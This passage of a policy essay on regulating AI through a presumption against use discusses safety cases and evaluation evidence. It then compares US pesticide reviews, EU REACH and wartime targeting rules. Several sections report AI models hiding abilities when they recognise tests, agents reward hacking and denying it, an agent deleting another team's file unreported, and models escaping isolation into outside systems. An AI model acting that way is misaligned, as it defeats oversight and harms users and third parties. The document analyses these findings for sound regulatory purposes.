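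A second problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Consider again the reviewer who starts by estimating a 30% chance that a system is unsafe. Suppose a safe model always passes the test, where passing means that the testers find no dangerous ability.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 18% |
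| Strong elicitation | 5% | 2% |
| Strong elicitation, but a fifth of dangerous models recognise the test and hide their ability | 24% | 9% |
| Any number of further tests that the same models recognise | At least 20% | At least 8% |

More testing helps with ordinary errors, but it barely helps detect models that hide their ability, because a model that hides it in the first test also hides it in the fiftieth. A developer that files fifty clean results may therefore have little more evidence than one that files two.

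Nobody knows what share of models would do this. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI systems could sometimes recognise a test. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that this had become more common and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Building tests from real work is a partial remedy, because a model should find them harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI replays records from its coding assistant to see how a new model would have acted, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

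Developers of the most capable models are losing the option of arguing that those models can't do serious damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated a model, Astra, "Critical" for cyberattacks for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to base its case for release on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to do harm.

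Even an accurate capability test measures only part of a model's risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. The damage also depends on who can use the model and what else they need to cause harm, and a capability score measures neither.

### Tests of safeguards

Gray Swan also tests how well models resist "jailbreaks", messages written to get around their safeguards. The first column of figures below gives its results for attacks seeking help with biological weapons. The other two columns show the calculated chance of at least one success over repeated attempts, assuming each attempt is independent.

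| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

A safeguard that blocks 97% of attempts is poor protection against an attacker who keeps trying, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account. Treating each attempt as independent may overstate the danger, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones. A successful jailbreak may also produce an answer that is wrong or already in a textbook. A safeguard test should therefore measure whether attackers got useful help, and should cover account closures and human reviews as well as the model.

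Even a perfect score would cover only the attacks the testers tried. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests and keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes its results more informative than those from a test a company writes for itself, but they cannot rule out new kinds of attack later.

### Agents that cheat

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. One example is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing what the user wanted. Testers usually rely on human inspectors or other AI models to detect it, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, though an agent could still find others.

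Gray Swan published its own cheating rates on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
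| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. Those near the top are less certain, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

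A regulator could use these figures to refuse an agent that cheats in half its runs. It could not conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat in 0.8% of real tasks, because the 25 scenarios are not a sample of what customers ask for. The figures also don't measure how serious the cheating would be. An agent that handles 1,000 invoices a day and cheats on 0.8% of them would take eight bad shortcuts a day, which might be minor or might amount to fraud.

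The result for one agent may also not hold for a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

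These experiments undermine any safety case in which the applicant tests one agent and then asks for permission to run hundreds. They also support the last step in Clymer and colleagues' procedure, which is to examine how the parts of a system act together. Permission should cover only single agents if the applicant has not tested them in groups.

An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence too. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cyber tasks and looked for cheating. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

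### Records of real use

Deployment records avoid the problem of artificial tests because real users supply the tasks. They work best for harms that are common and easy to notice. A developer with a billion recorded conversations can estimate quite precisely how often its model gives bad medical advice, if someone checks a representative sample.

Public reports are a poor substitute for that sample. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described online, 121 of which an AI model rated as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the collection cannot provide a failure rate. A regulator can still use it to decide which failures to test for.

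A developer's incident records may also be clean because nobody has looked for failures. Suppose an agent sends the police a false tip through a public website in July, and its developer does not find out until September. In August, the records would show no sign of the tip. A regulator should therefore ask how the developer looks for failures and how long it usually takes to find one.

Past use is weak evidence that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Almost every dangerous model would go a year without causing mass deaths, so the likelihood ratio for such a record is close to 1. The record also comes from an older model, and a new one is worrying because it can do more.

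### Outside audits and interpretability

Auditors can check whether a developer ran the tests it describes, left out bad results or allowed too little time for elicitation. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

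This improves on a report that outsiders must take on trust. But an auditor can only confirm that a test was done well. If the test cannot detect a model that hides its abilities, even an honest audit of the test will not reveal those abilities. OpenAI also set up the programme itself. Under a presumption against use, the regulator should choose the auditors and decide what they may see.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might detect what the other evidence misses. Wasil and colleagues suggest a test in which researchers train some models to follow instructions only when monitored and others to follow them always. The researchers would then choose situations in which both kinds give identical answers, and a developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone.

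Suppose a tool detected 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. In the earlier example, where a fifth of dangerous models hide their ability, adding a clean result from this tool would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 9% to less than 3%. No number of extra capability tests could lower it as much, because they depend on the model's behaviour and the tool does not. However, models that researchers made deceptive on purpose may differ internally from one that became deceptive by accident.

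In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. The field has grown since, and one of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, specialises in it. For now, a regulator should give reassuring interpretability results only a little weight, but treat an alarming one as a reason to refuse.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company combines these kinds of evidence. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to the public. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models, because it does not think that alignment (training a model to behave as intended) can yet prevent harm by itself.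 Once staff or customers use a model, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

Two incidents show why the assumptions in a safety case need checking. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI strengthened its isolation, but on 20 September a model in training again gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the work two and a half hours later. The assumption that "the model cannot reach the internet" would have been wrong both times, while the claim that "we will detect a breach within an hour" would have held in the second incident.

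OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any leading model continues reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI does not claim to have a complete one. OpenAI expects that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

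Anthropic took a similar step in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The report concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and METR, which reviewed it, agreed. A regulator would have to ask what probability "very low" means. If it means 1 in 1,000, the risk would be within Clymer and colleagues' example of an acceptable limit but 100 times higher than Wasil and colleagues' example.

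### Developers who set their own thresholds

Leading companies already publish frameworks that state which abilities are too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Singhal (2026) objects in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the developer under examination decides which risks are tolerable. Meta, for example, promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta judges what is acceptable. California requires large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. In Singhal's view, this reinforces the problem because the law then enforces a limit that the company wrote.

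Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, with oversight from a committee of the board. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It had also paused some of its training. Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The public has no common threshold for judging whether OpenAI was careful or Anthropic was complacent.

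A company can have good reason to rewrite its framework, since rules from 2023 could hardly anticipate the models of 2026. But if the company is free to change its own limit just as its model approaches that limit, it has not accepted a burden of proof. Wasil and colleagues' version avoids this problem because the regulator sets the thresholds the developer has to meet. The developer would still know more than the regulator about which tests its model is likely to pass, so the regulator should also approve the tests before the developer sees the results.

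Singhal also argues that better thresholds would not be enough, because risk arises from the model together with the people and tools around it. A developer can therefore keep its model within every limit while the wider system stays unsafe. This is a good reason to make the claim in a safety case cover users and connected tools. It is a weaker reason to abandon thresholds, because Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce harm, and a regulator needs some limit to decide whether the restriction is tight enough.

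### Limited permission or refusal

Suppose a developer's model is highly capable, its filters stop almost all known attacks, outside auditors have confirmed the results, and nobody has found signs of deception. One view is that the regulator should grant permission for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues would approve a system for a stated period, require a new assessment to extend the approval, and let auditors revoke it if the evidence changed. Raman and colleagues favour "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. If regulators wait for perfect evidence, the presumption becomes a ban, and the public loses whatever the model would have contributed to medicine or science.

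The opposing view is that no amount of current evidence can rebut a presumption about catastrophic harm. The relevant probabilities are too small to measure, a model may pass safety tests because it recognised that it was being tested, and a leading developer says it is still working towards full safety cases. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad plausible range. If that range runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, an applicant with the burden of persuasion has not shown that the risk is below a limit of 1 in 100,000.

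A time limit only partly answers this. Suppose a regulator accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe for each six-month permission. Over 20 years, one developer would receive 40 permissions, with a combined risk of about 4%. With ten developers, the combined risk would be about 33%. The limit helps if trouble builds up slowly enough for the regulator to notice and withdraw permission, but not if someone steals the model in the first month, because nobody can recall the copies.

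Both views can be right because they concern different claims. Today's evidence can support permitting a stated version of a model to run on the developer's own servers when the concern is a common harm that monitoring would reveal. It can also support permitting a model that is plainly too weak to help with a catastrophe. But it cannot show that a model as capable as Astra, open to everyone, has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

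For such a model, the regulator could approve ordinary uses and restrict dangerous abilities to people it can identify. OpenAI already limits some of its cyber and biology tools to vetted defenders and researchers. The permission should end when the model changes or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months and to revise them if further training changes a model's abilities. Six months is too long to be the only limit, since less than three months separated OpenAI's report on Astra from Gray Swan's results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

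Restricting abilities in this way leaves the risk that the safeguards fail or the model is stolen. A government may decide to accept that risk because the benefits are large or because a rival country will build the model anyway. It should then use an exception for overriding public interest, like the one in European nature law, and publish its reasons. Recording the presumption as rebutted would mislead the public about what the developer had proved.

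## Running the procedure: the American pesticide presumption

A good standard of proof achieves little if the regulator needs ten years to apply it. The closest precedent for running a presumption against use is the "rebuttable presumption against registration", which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted for pesticides in 1975. Manufacturers bore the burden of persuasion. The EPA planned to finish each review in about 300 days, but most took years, and the pesticides usually stayed on sale in the meantime.

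### How the burden moved to pesticide makers

Since 1947, American companies have had to register a pesticide before selling it. If the Department of Agriculture objected to a product, the company could register it "under protest" and keep selling it until the government proved its case. Congress abolished protest registration in 1964, but the department still rarely acted against a pesticide on safety grounds.

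In 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, asked the department to cancel every registration of the insecticide DDT and to suspend sales in the meantime. The department began cancelling some uses, continued to study the others and did not answer the request for suspension. A federal appeals court treated that silence as a refusal, which the group could challenge. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, Chief Judge Bazelon (1971) then held that any substantial question about a pesticide's safety obliged the government to start cancellation proceedings, in which the manufacturer had to prove the product safe. Officials could not avoid those public proceedings by continuing to study the question in private.

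A later case divided the burden more precisely. The EPA, which had taken over pesticide regulation in 1970, suspended most uses of heptachlor and chlordane because the two chemicals caused cancer in laboratory animals. Their manufacturer, Velsicol, objected that the animal tests were inconclusive. In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Leventhal (1977) upheld a rule that gave the EPA the burden of producing an initial case and the company the burden of persuasion. The EPA needed to show only a substantial likelihood of serious harm.

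Congress was more sympathetic to farmers. Its 1972 pesticide law required the EPA to weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and to review all of the roughly 35,000 products already registered. In 1975, after complaints that the EPA neglected the benefits, Congress also required it to consult the Department of Agriculture and an independent scientific panel before cancelling a product.

### What started a review

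The EPA had to open a review if a pesticide met any of three risk criteria, which National Academies Press' *FIFRA and the RPAR Process* sets out:

- it was acutely poisonous to people, domestic animals or wildlife, as measured by lethal doses;
- it caused cancer, genetic mutations or other long-term harm in people or test animals, or threatened wildlife populations;
- it had no antidote or emergency treatment.

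The benefits of the pesticide did not count at this stage.

These criteria required evidence of danger, and that evidence often did not exist. GAO's *Federal Pesticide Registration Program*, an audit by the office that examines federal agencies for Congress, found that companies had never submitted safety data for many pesticides on the market. An untested pesticide could not meet the cancer criterion, so a manufacturer that had never tested for cancer was less likely to face review than one whose tests had found it. A presumption triggered by a listed use, such as emergency dispatch, avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone has tested the AI system.

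### The timetable

The EPA set out its reasoning in four "position documents". The table shows the ideal schedule.

| Day | Step | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The EPA notifies the companies and publishes its evidence of risk | Position Document 1 |
| 45 (105 with an extension) | Companies and others submit their rebuttals | |
| 180 | The EPA decides whether they have rebutted the risks | Position Document 2 |
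| 240 | The EPA weighs risks against benefits, proposes a decision and sends it for outside review | Position Document 3 |
| 270 | The scientific panel and the Department of Agriculture reply | |
| 300 | The EPA makes its final decision | Position Document 4 |

A company could rebut the presumption by showing that the EPA had wrongly found that the pesticide met the criteria, that the company could reduce the risk until significant harm was unlikely, or that the benefits exceeded the risks. The ambulance company might similarly argue that a damaging study had tested an old version of its software, that a dispatcher checking each ranking would catch the errors, or that faster answers saved more callers than wrong rankings harmed.

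The EPA and the Department of Agriculture estimated the benefits together. They counted the effects on farmers and consumers, but the EPA's rules barred them from counting the manufacturer's lost sales. An AI regulator should also exclude lost sales, because otherwise a popular but unsafe product would be harder to refuse than an unpopular one.

The EPA could also restrict a pesticide without banning it everywhere. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Costle* (1980), the agency restricted chlorobenzilate in four citrus-growing states and banned it in the rest of the country.

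### One pesticide from notice to withdrawal

Farmers used ethylene dibromide (EDB) to kill worms in soil, and millers used it on grain and machinery. In 1975, according to the EPA, the National Cancer Institute warned that EDB appeared to cause cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA opened its review in December 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service (1984), the EPA's notice cited cancer, mutations and other harm in test animals, and reported that EDB had been found in food. On the ideal schedule, the EPA would have made its final decision by late 1978.

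Instead, the EPA took until December 1980 to find that the companies had not rebutted the presumption and to propose cancelling many uses of EDB, including on stored grain. It would have let farmers keep using EDB in soil because this did not seem to expose people significantly. Soil treatment made up more than 90% of EDB's agricultural use by weight, according to a separate Congressional Research Service report (1984).

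Almost three more years passed without a final decision. *Pesticide Safety Regulation under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act* (Gasior, 1989), a critical law review note based partly on congressional hearings, describes how the EPA kept accepting the manufacturer's arguments long after the deadlines. Much of this material had nothing to do with whether EDB was dangerous, and the EPA received it in closed meetings that left no official record.

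Then EDB was found in groundwater. On 30 September 1983 the EPA issued an emergency order that immediately stopped its sale for use in soil, which was the main use the agency had planned to keep and the first it had to stop. Farmers could still use up the stock they already had.

The EPA also announced that month that it would cancel EDB's use on grain and milling machinery. But Havender (1984) pointed out in *What Wasn't Said About EDB* that this use could continue through about two years of hearings and appeals, even though the EPA's own document estimated three extra cancers per 1,000 people. In February 1984, after more data came in on residues in grain products, the EPA suspended these uses too, as Aidala (1984) describes in *Ethylene Dibromide*. An EPA document from 1980 had already cited studies showing that some EDB remained in baked goods, according to a third report by the Congressional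 Research Service (1984).

The presumption had mainly produced documents by the time the EPA used its emergency powers to take EDB off the market for these uses, more than six years after the review began.

### What the reviews achieved

By mid-1979 the EPA had begun fewer than 30 reviews and finished seven. GAO's *Delays and Unresolved Issues Plague New Pesticide Protection Programs* (1980) credited the programme with ending some or all uses of about 20 dangerous pesticides, but found it too slow.

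GAO (1986) later counted 32 completed reviews, which had generally taken two to six years each. The EPA acted in all but one. It cancelled every use of a handful of pesticides, and cancelled some uses of the other 26 or restricted them. This suggests that the criteria identified real problems, although the EPA may also have started with the clearest cases. The total number of reviews eventually passed 100, according to EPA's *Special Review Process*.

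The programme was small for its task. About 600 active ingredients were on the market, and by one estimate 40% of them, or 240, might need a review. At 32 reviews in roughly ten years, getting through all 240 would have taken 75 years.

GAO reports that the programme's budget fell from $13.4 million in 1980 to $5.8 million in 1985, and its staff from about 113 to 48. Gasior adds that the EPA began no reviews between April 1981 and March 1984, although by 1984 it had identified 68 candidates. An EPA official told Congress that it would be more efficient to gather all the data on a pesticide before starting a review. That might have shortened the review, but the public would have been exposed to the pesticide in the meantime.

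### Why delay favoured the manufacturer

A company that lost its review could demand a formal hearing and then go to court. *Regulating Pesticides*, Hornstein's 1993 study for a federal advisory body, found that these hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days. Unless the EPA suspended the product, the company could keep selling it throughout.

Suppose the ambulance company earned $200,000 a month in profit from its software and its lawyers cost $50,000 a month. A 300-day review followed by a 1,000-day hearing would last about 43 months. If the software stayed on the market during that time, the company would earn $8.6 million and spend $2.15 million on lawyers, so it would make money by fighting even if it were certain to lose. If the software had to stay off the market until the company won, it would lose $200,000 in profit for each month of delay.

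Doubt about the science also worked in the manufacturer's favour, even though the manufacturer was supposed to bear the burden of persuasion. In 1985 the EPA proposed to cancel the food uses of Alar, a chemical that made apples redder and easier to store. Its scientific panel found fault with the cancer studies, so the EPA dropped the proposal and ordered more tests. Alar was still on sale in 1986.

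In 1985 the EPA renamed the process "Special Review" and issued new criteria and procedures intended to make it more efficient. The new name no longer described the product as presumed unsafe. Under the rules, the EPA still expected to start cancellation proceedings unless someone showed that the agency was wrong about the risk or that the benefits outweighed the risk. Pesticides still stayed on sale during the review, and Hornstein found that some Special Reviews lasted more than a decade.

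### A date after which use must stop

The European Union's REACH regulation of 2006, by contrast, sets a "sunset date" for each dangerous chemical on its authorisation list, after which companies may not use the chemical without permission. An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The EU's courts have held that an applicant fails if real doubt remains about whether there is an alternative.

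A company that applies in time, usually at least 18 months before the sunset date, may keep using the substance until the European Commission decides, so delay can still help the applicant. Chromium trioxide, used in metal plating, had a sunset date in September 2017, but the Commission did not rule on one large joint application until December 2020.

The Commission has granted far more applications than it has refused. As with drug approvals, this doesn't prove the Commission is lenient, because companies with weak cases may switch to another chemical instead of applying. The main advantage over the American procedure is that a company that does nothing loses the right to use the substance, whereas in the United States it lost nothing until the EPA acted.

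### Silence and deadlines

Like the review of old drugs, the pesticide reviews are a reason to make permission for existing AI systems expire automatically. Hornstein proposed automatically suspending high-priority pesticides if the company had not filled significant gaps in its data by a date set by Congress. Under the law at the time, a company whose registration was suspended got it back in full as soon as it supplied the missing data. Hornstein would have added fines for late data.

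To avoid the REACH problem, the conditions on a system that stays in use during its review should tighten if the company causes delays. Evidence that arrives after the deadline should go into a new application, so that a company cannot prolong a review by sending more documents, as happened with EDB.

A new system should stay forbidden until the regulator decides on it. A slow regulator could then keep good software away from callers, so the applicant should be able to ask a court to order a decision once the deadline has passed. The court should not judge the software itself. This is better than automatic approval, which would allow the software without anyone having checked the evidence.

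People who want a permission withdrawn need the same right. In 2007 two environmental groups asked the EPA to ban food containing residues of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that, as the EPA has recognised, probably harms infants exposed before birth. Judge Rakoff recounts that the EPA took no final action for more than a decade, despite the court's repeated orders to move forward. A court order alone may therefore be too weak. The statute could also make the permission lapse if the regulator misses a deadline set by the court.

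### Staff and fees

From 1980 to 1985 the EPA programme used about 435 staff-years. It finished about 25 reviews between mid-1979 and late 1985, which is very roughly 17 staff-years per completed review, including time spent on reviews still under way. An AI regulator with 50 staff and the same workload per case would finish about three reviews a year. If it received 40 applications a year, its backlog would grow by about 37 annually. A legislature should estimate the backlog before it writes the list of covered uses, and shorten the list if it will not pay for the staff needed.

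Charging manufacturers fees can help. A 1988 law imposed fees meant to raise about $25 million in 1989 and set deadlines for companies to identify and supply missing data on older pesticides, according to the page for GAO's *Pesticides* (1986), which also tracks what happened after the audit. Congress considered deadlines for Special Reviews but never enacted them.

The legislature should set the fee itself and charge it when a company applies, whatever the outcome, to avoid the dependence on industry fees that critics see at the FDA. It should also fund the regulator for several years at a time, so that a new administration cannot quickly stop reviews by cutting the budget. Blocking new systems until they pass review would give AI developers a reason to lobby for more reviewers, whereas pesticide makers gained when the EPA was short of staff.

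### Testing and secrecy

In 1976 a government scientist discovered by chance that Industrial BioTest Laboratories, which tested products for many pesticide makers, had falsified many studies. The EPA estimated that the company had carried out 35% to 40% of the country's toxicology tests, and eventually judged 90% of the company's studies invalid.

According to testimony that Gasior cites, the EPA believed it needed evidence of harm to cancel a registration, even if the supporting data were false. An invalid study could not provide that evidence, so a product could stay registered even after the fraud was discovered. An AI statute should end a permission automatically if the evidence behind it proves false, without requiring anyone to show that the system is dangerous. The regulator should also choose the testing laboratory and bill the applicant, because a laboratory chosen by the applicant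 has a reason to please it.

Secrecy also made it hard for companies to share the cost of testing "inert" ingredients, which don't attack the pest but may still be toxic. The law treated these ingredients as trade secrets, and GAO found that the EPA could not tell companies who else used the same ingredient. In 1988 the EPA created a confidential way to share data, but companies had hardly used it by May 1990.

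An AI regulator should publish which general-purpose model each approved product relies on. The ambulance company and a hospital using the same model could then pay jointly for some of the tests. The regulator should also publish test results, error rates and the reasons for its decisions, but it can keep source code, the model's parameters and recordings of callers confidential.

### Capture and public comment

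Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The Department of Agriculture was vulnerable to capture because it had to promote farm production as well as police pesticides. Gasior cites a 1968 audit which found that the department had reported no violators for prosecution in 13 years, even for repeated major violations. A ministry responsible for growing the AI industry should therefore not also decide whether AI products are safe.

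The EPA had no such double role, but it still settled important questions privately. Gasior reports that between 1981 and 1984 its officials held closed meetings with industry executives in place of formal reviews. In a later legal settlement, the EPA agreed to keep a public file on each pesticide under review and to reconsider its decisions on 13 pesticides.

A private settlement can overlook known risks, as happened with the pesticide chlordane. In 1978 the EPA and Velsicol, the manufacturer, agreed to end most uses of chlordane but not the main one, killing termites under houses. The US Air Force had already found chlordane in the air of many treated homes. It had taken 774 air samples in 753 homes, and 62% contained more than traces. None of the 22 untreated homes in the study had any. The EPA knew of some of these problems but did not consider them in the settlement, according to GAO's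 *Need For a Formal Risk/Benefit Review of the Pesticide Chlordane* (1980). GAO concluded that the EPA's own rules required such a review because chlordane caused cancer in mice.

A company may be less willing to agree to a quick fix if every discussion is open to the public. Hornstein suggests a compromise in which the regulator could negotiate privately but would have to announce the talks at the start, accept evidence from anyone, publish a record of each meeting, and allow 30 days for comment on the proposed change. Afterwards, both sides would have to publish what they learned about whether the change had worked. This procedure would suit the ambulance software if, for example, the company offered to send all calls from children to a human dispatcher.

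Supporters and opponents of a use should also have the same right to a hearing. Manufacturers could demand one when the EPA cancelled a pesticide, but in the chlorobenzilate case the court upheld the EPA's refusal to give the Environmental Defense Fund a hearing on the restrictions. A patients' group should be able to challenge an approval if the ambulance company can challenge a refusal.

### Renewal and emergency withdrawal

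Congress let tens of thousands of pesticides onto the market before it asked for modern safety tests, and then wanted all of them reviewed within about four years. An AI regulator can avoid such a backlog by granting permission for a fixed term and spreading out the renewal dates. If 500 approved systems each had a five-year term, about 100 would come up for renewal each year. Most renewals would have to be much simpler than a first review, and a system would get another full review only if the system, its use or its record had changed significantly.

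The EPA could conditionally register a new pesticide before its tests were complete if the company promised to finish them. Officials had expected to use this power rarely, but GAO found that about half of the new active ingredients since 1978 had entered the market this way. The EPA had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had kept their promises, and would have had to search its paper files by hand to find out. If a conditional AI permission ends automatically when the promised trial is late, enforcement doesn't depend on an official noticing the missed deadline.

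The regulator also needs to be able to act before it finishes a review. The EPA could stop sales at once in an emergency, as it did with EDB, but an ordinary suspension required a hearing first if the company asked for one. For heptachlor and chlordane, almost five months passed between the EPA's notice and its order. The law also made the EPA begin full cancellation proceedings whenever it suspended a product for an imminent hazard. Hornstein wanted to separate suspension from cancellation because the prospect of a long hearing discouraged the EPA from taking even temporary action.

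As in drug law, an AI regulator should be able to suspend software before holding a hearing, which in this case should follow within days. If the company wins, the software can return to use. The order must cover copies already installed, unlike the EDB order, which let farmers use up their stocks. Each dispatch centre also needs enough trained people to take over the calls, or the regulator may hesitate to switch off unsafe software.

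## Deciding under doubt in war: humanitarian law and autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight, contains something close to a presumption against use. An army that is unsure whether a target is civilian has to treat it as civilian. This applies even though a soldier may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, and only the soldier's own side weighs the evidence. Pesticide reviews, by contrast, took years, and the manufacturer had to convince a separate agency.

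### Two rules for doubtful targets

Both rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If an army doubts whether the enemy is using such an object in a way that contributes effectively to military action, it must presume that the enemy is not.

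The presumption for objects is narrow. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that it excludes transport and communications facilities, which often serve armies as well as civilians. It also covers only the enemy's current use of an object, so it does not apply when a house matters militarily because of its location or because the enemy plans to use it later.

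The drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" in Article 50(1), the rule for people, to avoid confusion with the presumption that a captured fighter who claims to be a prisoner of war is one until a tribunal decides. Nasu and Watts infer that the article does not bring in a courtroom's burdens and standards of proof. That is a fair reading, since nobody argues a case on a battlefield. But the rule still forbids the attacker to fire when doubt remains, so in practice the attacker bears the burden of persuasion.

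### How much doubt is enough

The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers either rule, and governments disagree. Nasu and Watts collect several versions from military manuals:

| Manual | When the army must treat a target as civilian |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Only when there is "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | It depends on the degree of doubt, the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking |
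| Denmark | In cases of doubt, though the manual lists situations where the presumption does not apply |
| United States, 2015 | The law contains no such presumption |
| United States, 2023 | Always, unless the available information indicates a military target |

Norway's approach resembles the error-cost model because it compares the losses from the two possible mistakes. But it makes overrating a target more dangerous. A separate rule already forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a target's importance also lowers the certainty needed to identify it, a commander who overrates the target will accept both too much harm to civilians and too much doubt about what the target is.

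The United States never joined the Protocol. Its 2015 manual gave two practical reasons for rejecting the presumption: it would demand more certainty than combat allows, and it would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The second reason would count against any protection for civilians, since all such protections give fighters a reason to hide among them.

In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and said commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. A footnote adds that this presumption does not bring complex rules of evidence into combat.

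Nasu and Watts object that the American presumption now goes further than the Protocol, because it applies even when nobody has any doubt. The difference probably matters little in practice. If soldiers are taking fire from a house, the available information already indicates a military target.

A lawyer writing in the same Articles of War series makes the more serious objection that doubt almost always exists when an army chooses targets, and that legal advisers cannot tell a commander how much certainty is enough to overcome the presumption. The word "indicates" does not help them, because it could mean that one informant's tip ends the presumption, as on Thayer's view of evidence, or that the commander has to be convinced.

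### A system that reports 90% confidence

Suppose a drone's software assigns 90% confidence to the judgment that a house is an enemy command post. At best, that score is calibrated, meaning that nine out of ten houses with the same score in the developer's tests were command posts. But software can also assign 90% confidence and be right only 70% of the time, and nobody will know until someone checks its scores against the truth.

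Even a calibrated score depends on the mix of houses in the test. Suppose half of them were command posts, so the prior odds were 1 to 1. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. In a town where one house in 100 is a command post, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 99, so about 8% of the houses with this score would be command posts and the rest would be ordinary homes.

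| Share of houses in the area that are command posts | Chance that a house with this score is one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 97% |
| 50% (the test) | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

In the town where one house in 100 is a command post, the software would have to report about 99.9% for a house to have a 90% chance of being one. The table also assumes that homes and command posts each look the same in the town as they did in the test. If the enemy puts aerials on an empty house to make the army waste missiles, the score is even less reliable.

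A second look through the same camera adds little, because whatever misled the software is probably still in the picture. Evidence of a different kind can help much more. For example, an observer might see soldiers carrying radios in and out, which is 100 times as likely at a command post as at a home. The odds that the building is a command post would then rise from 9:99 to 900:99, which brings the probability back to about 90%.

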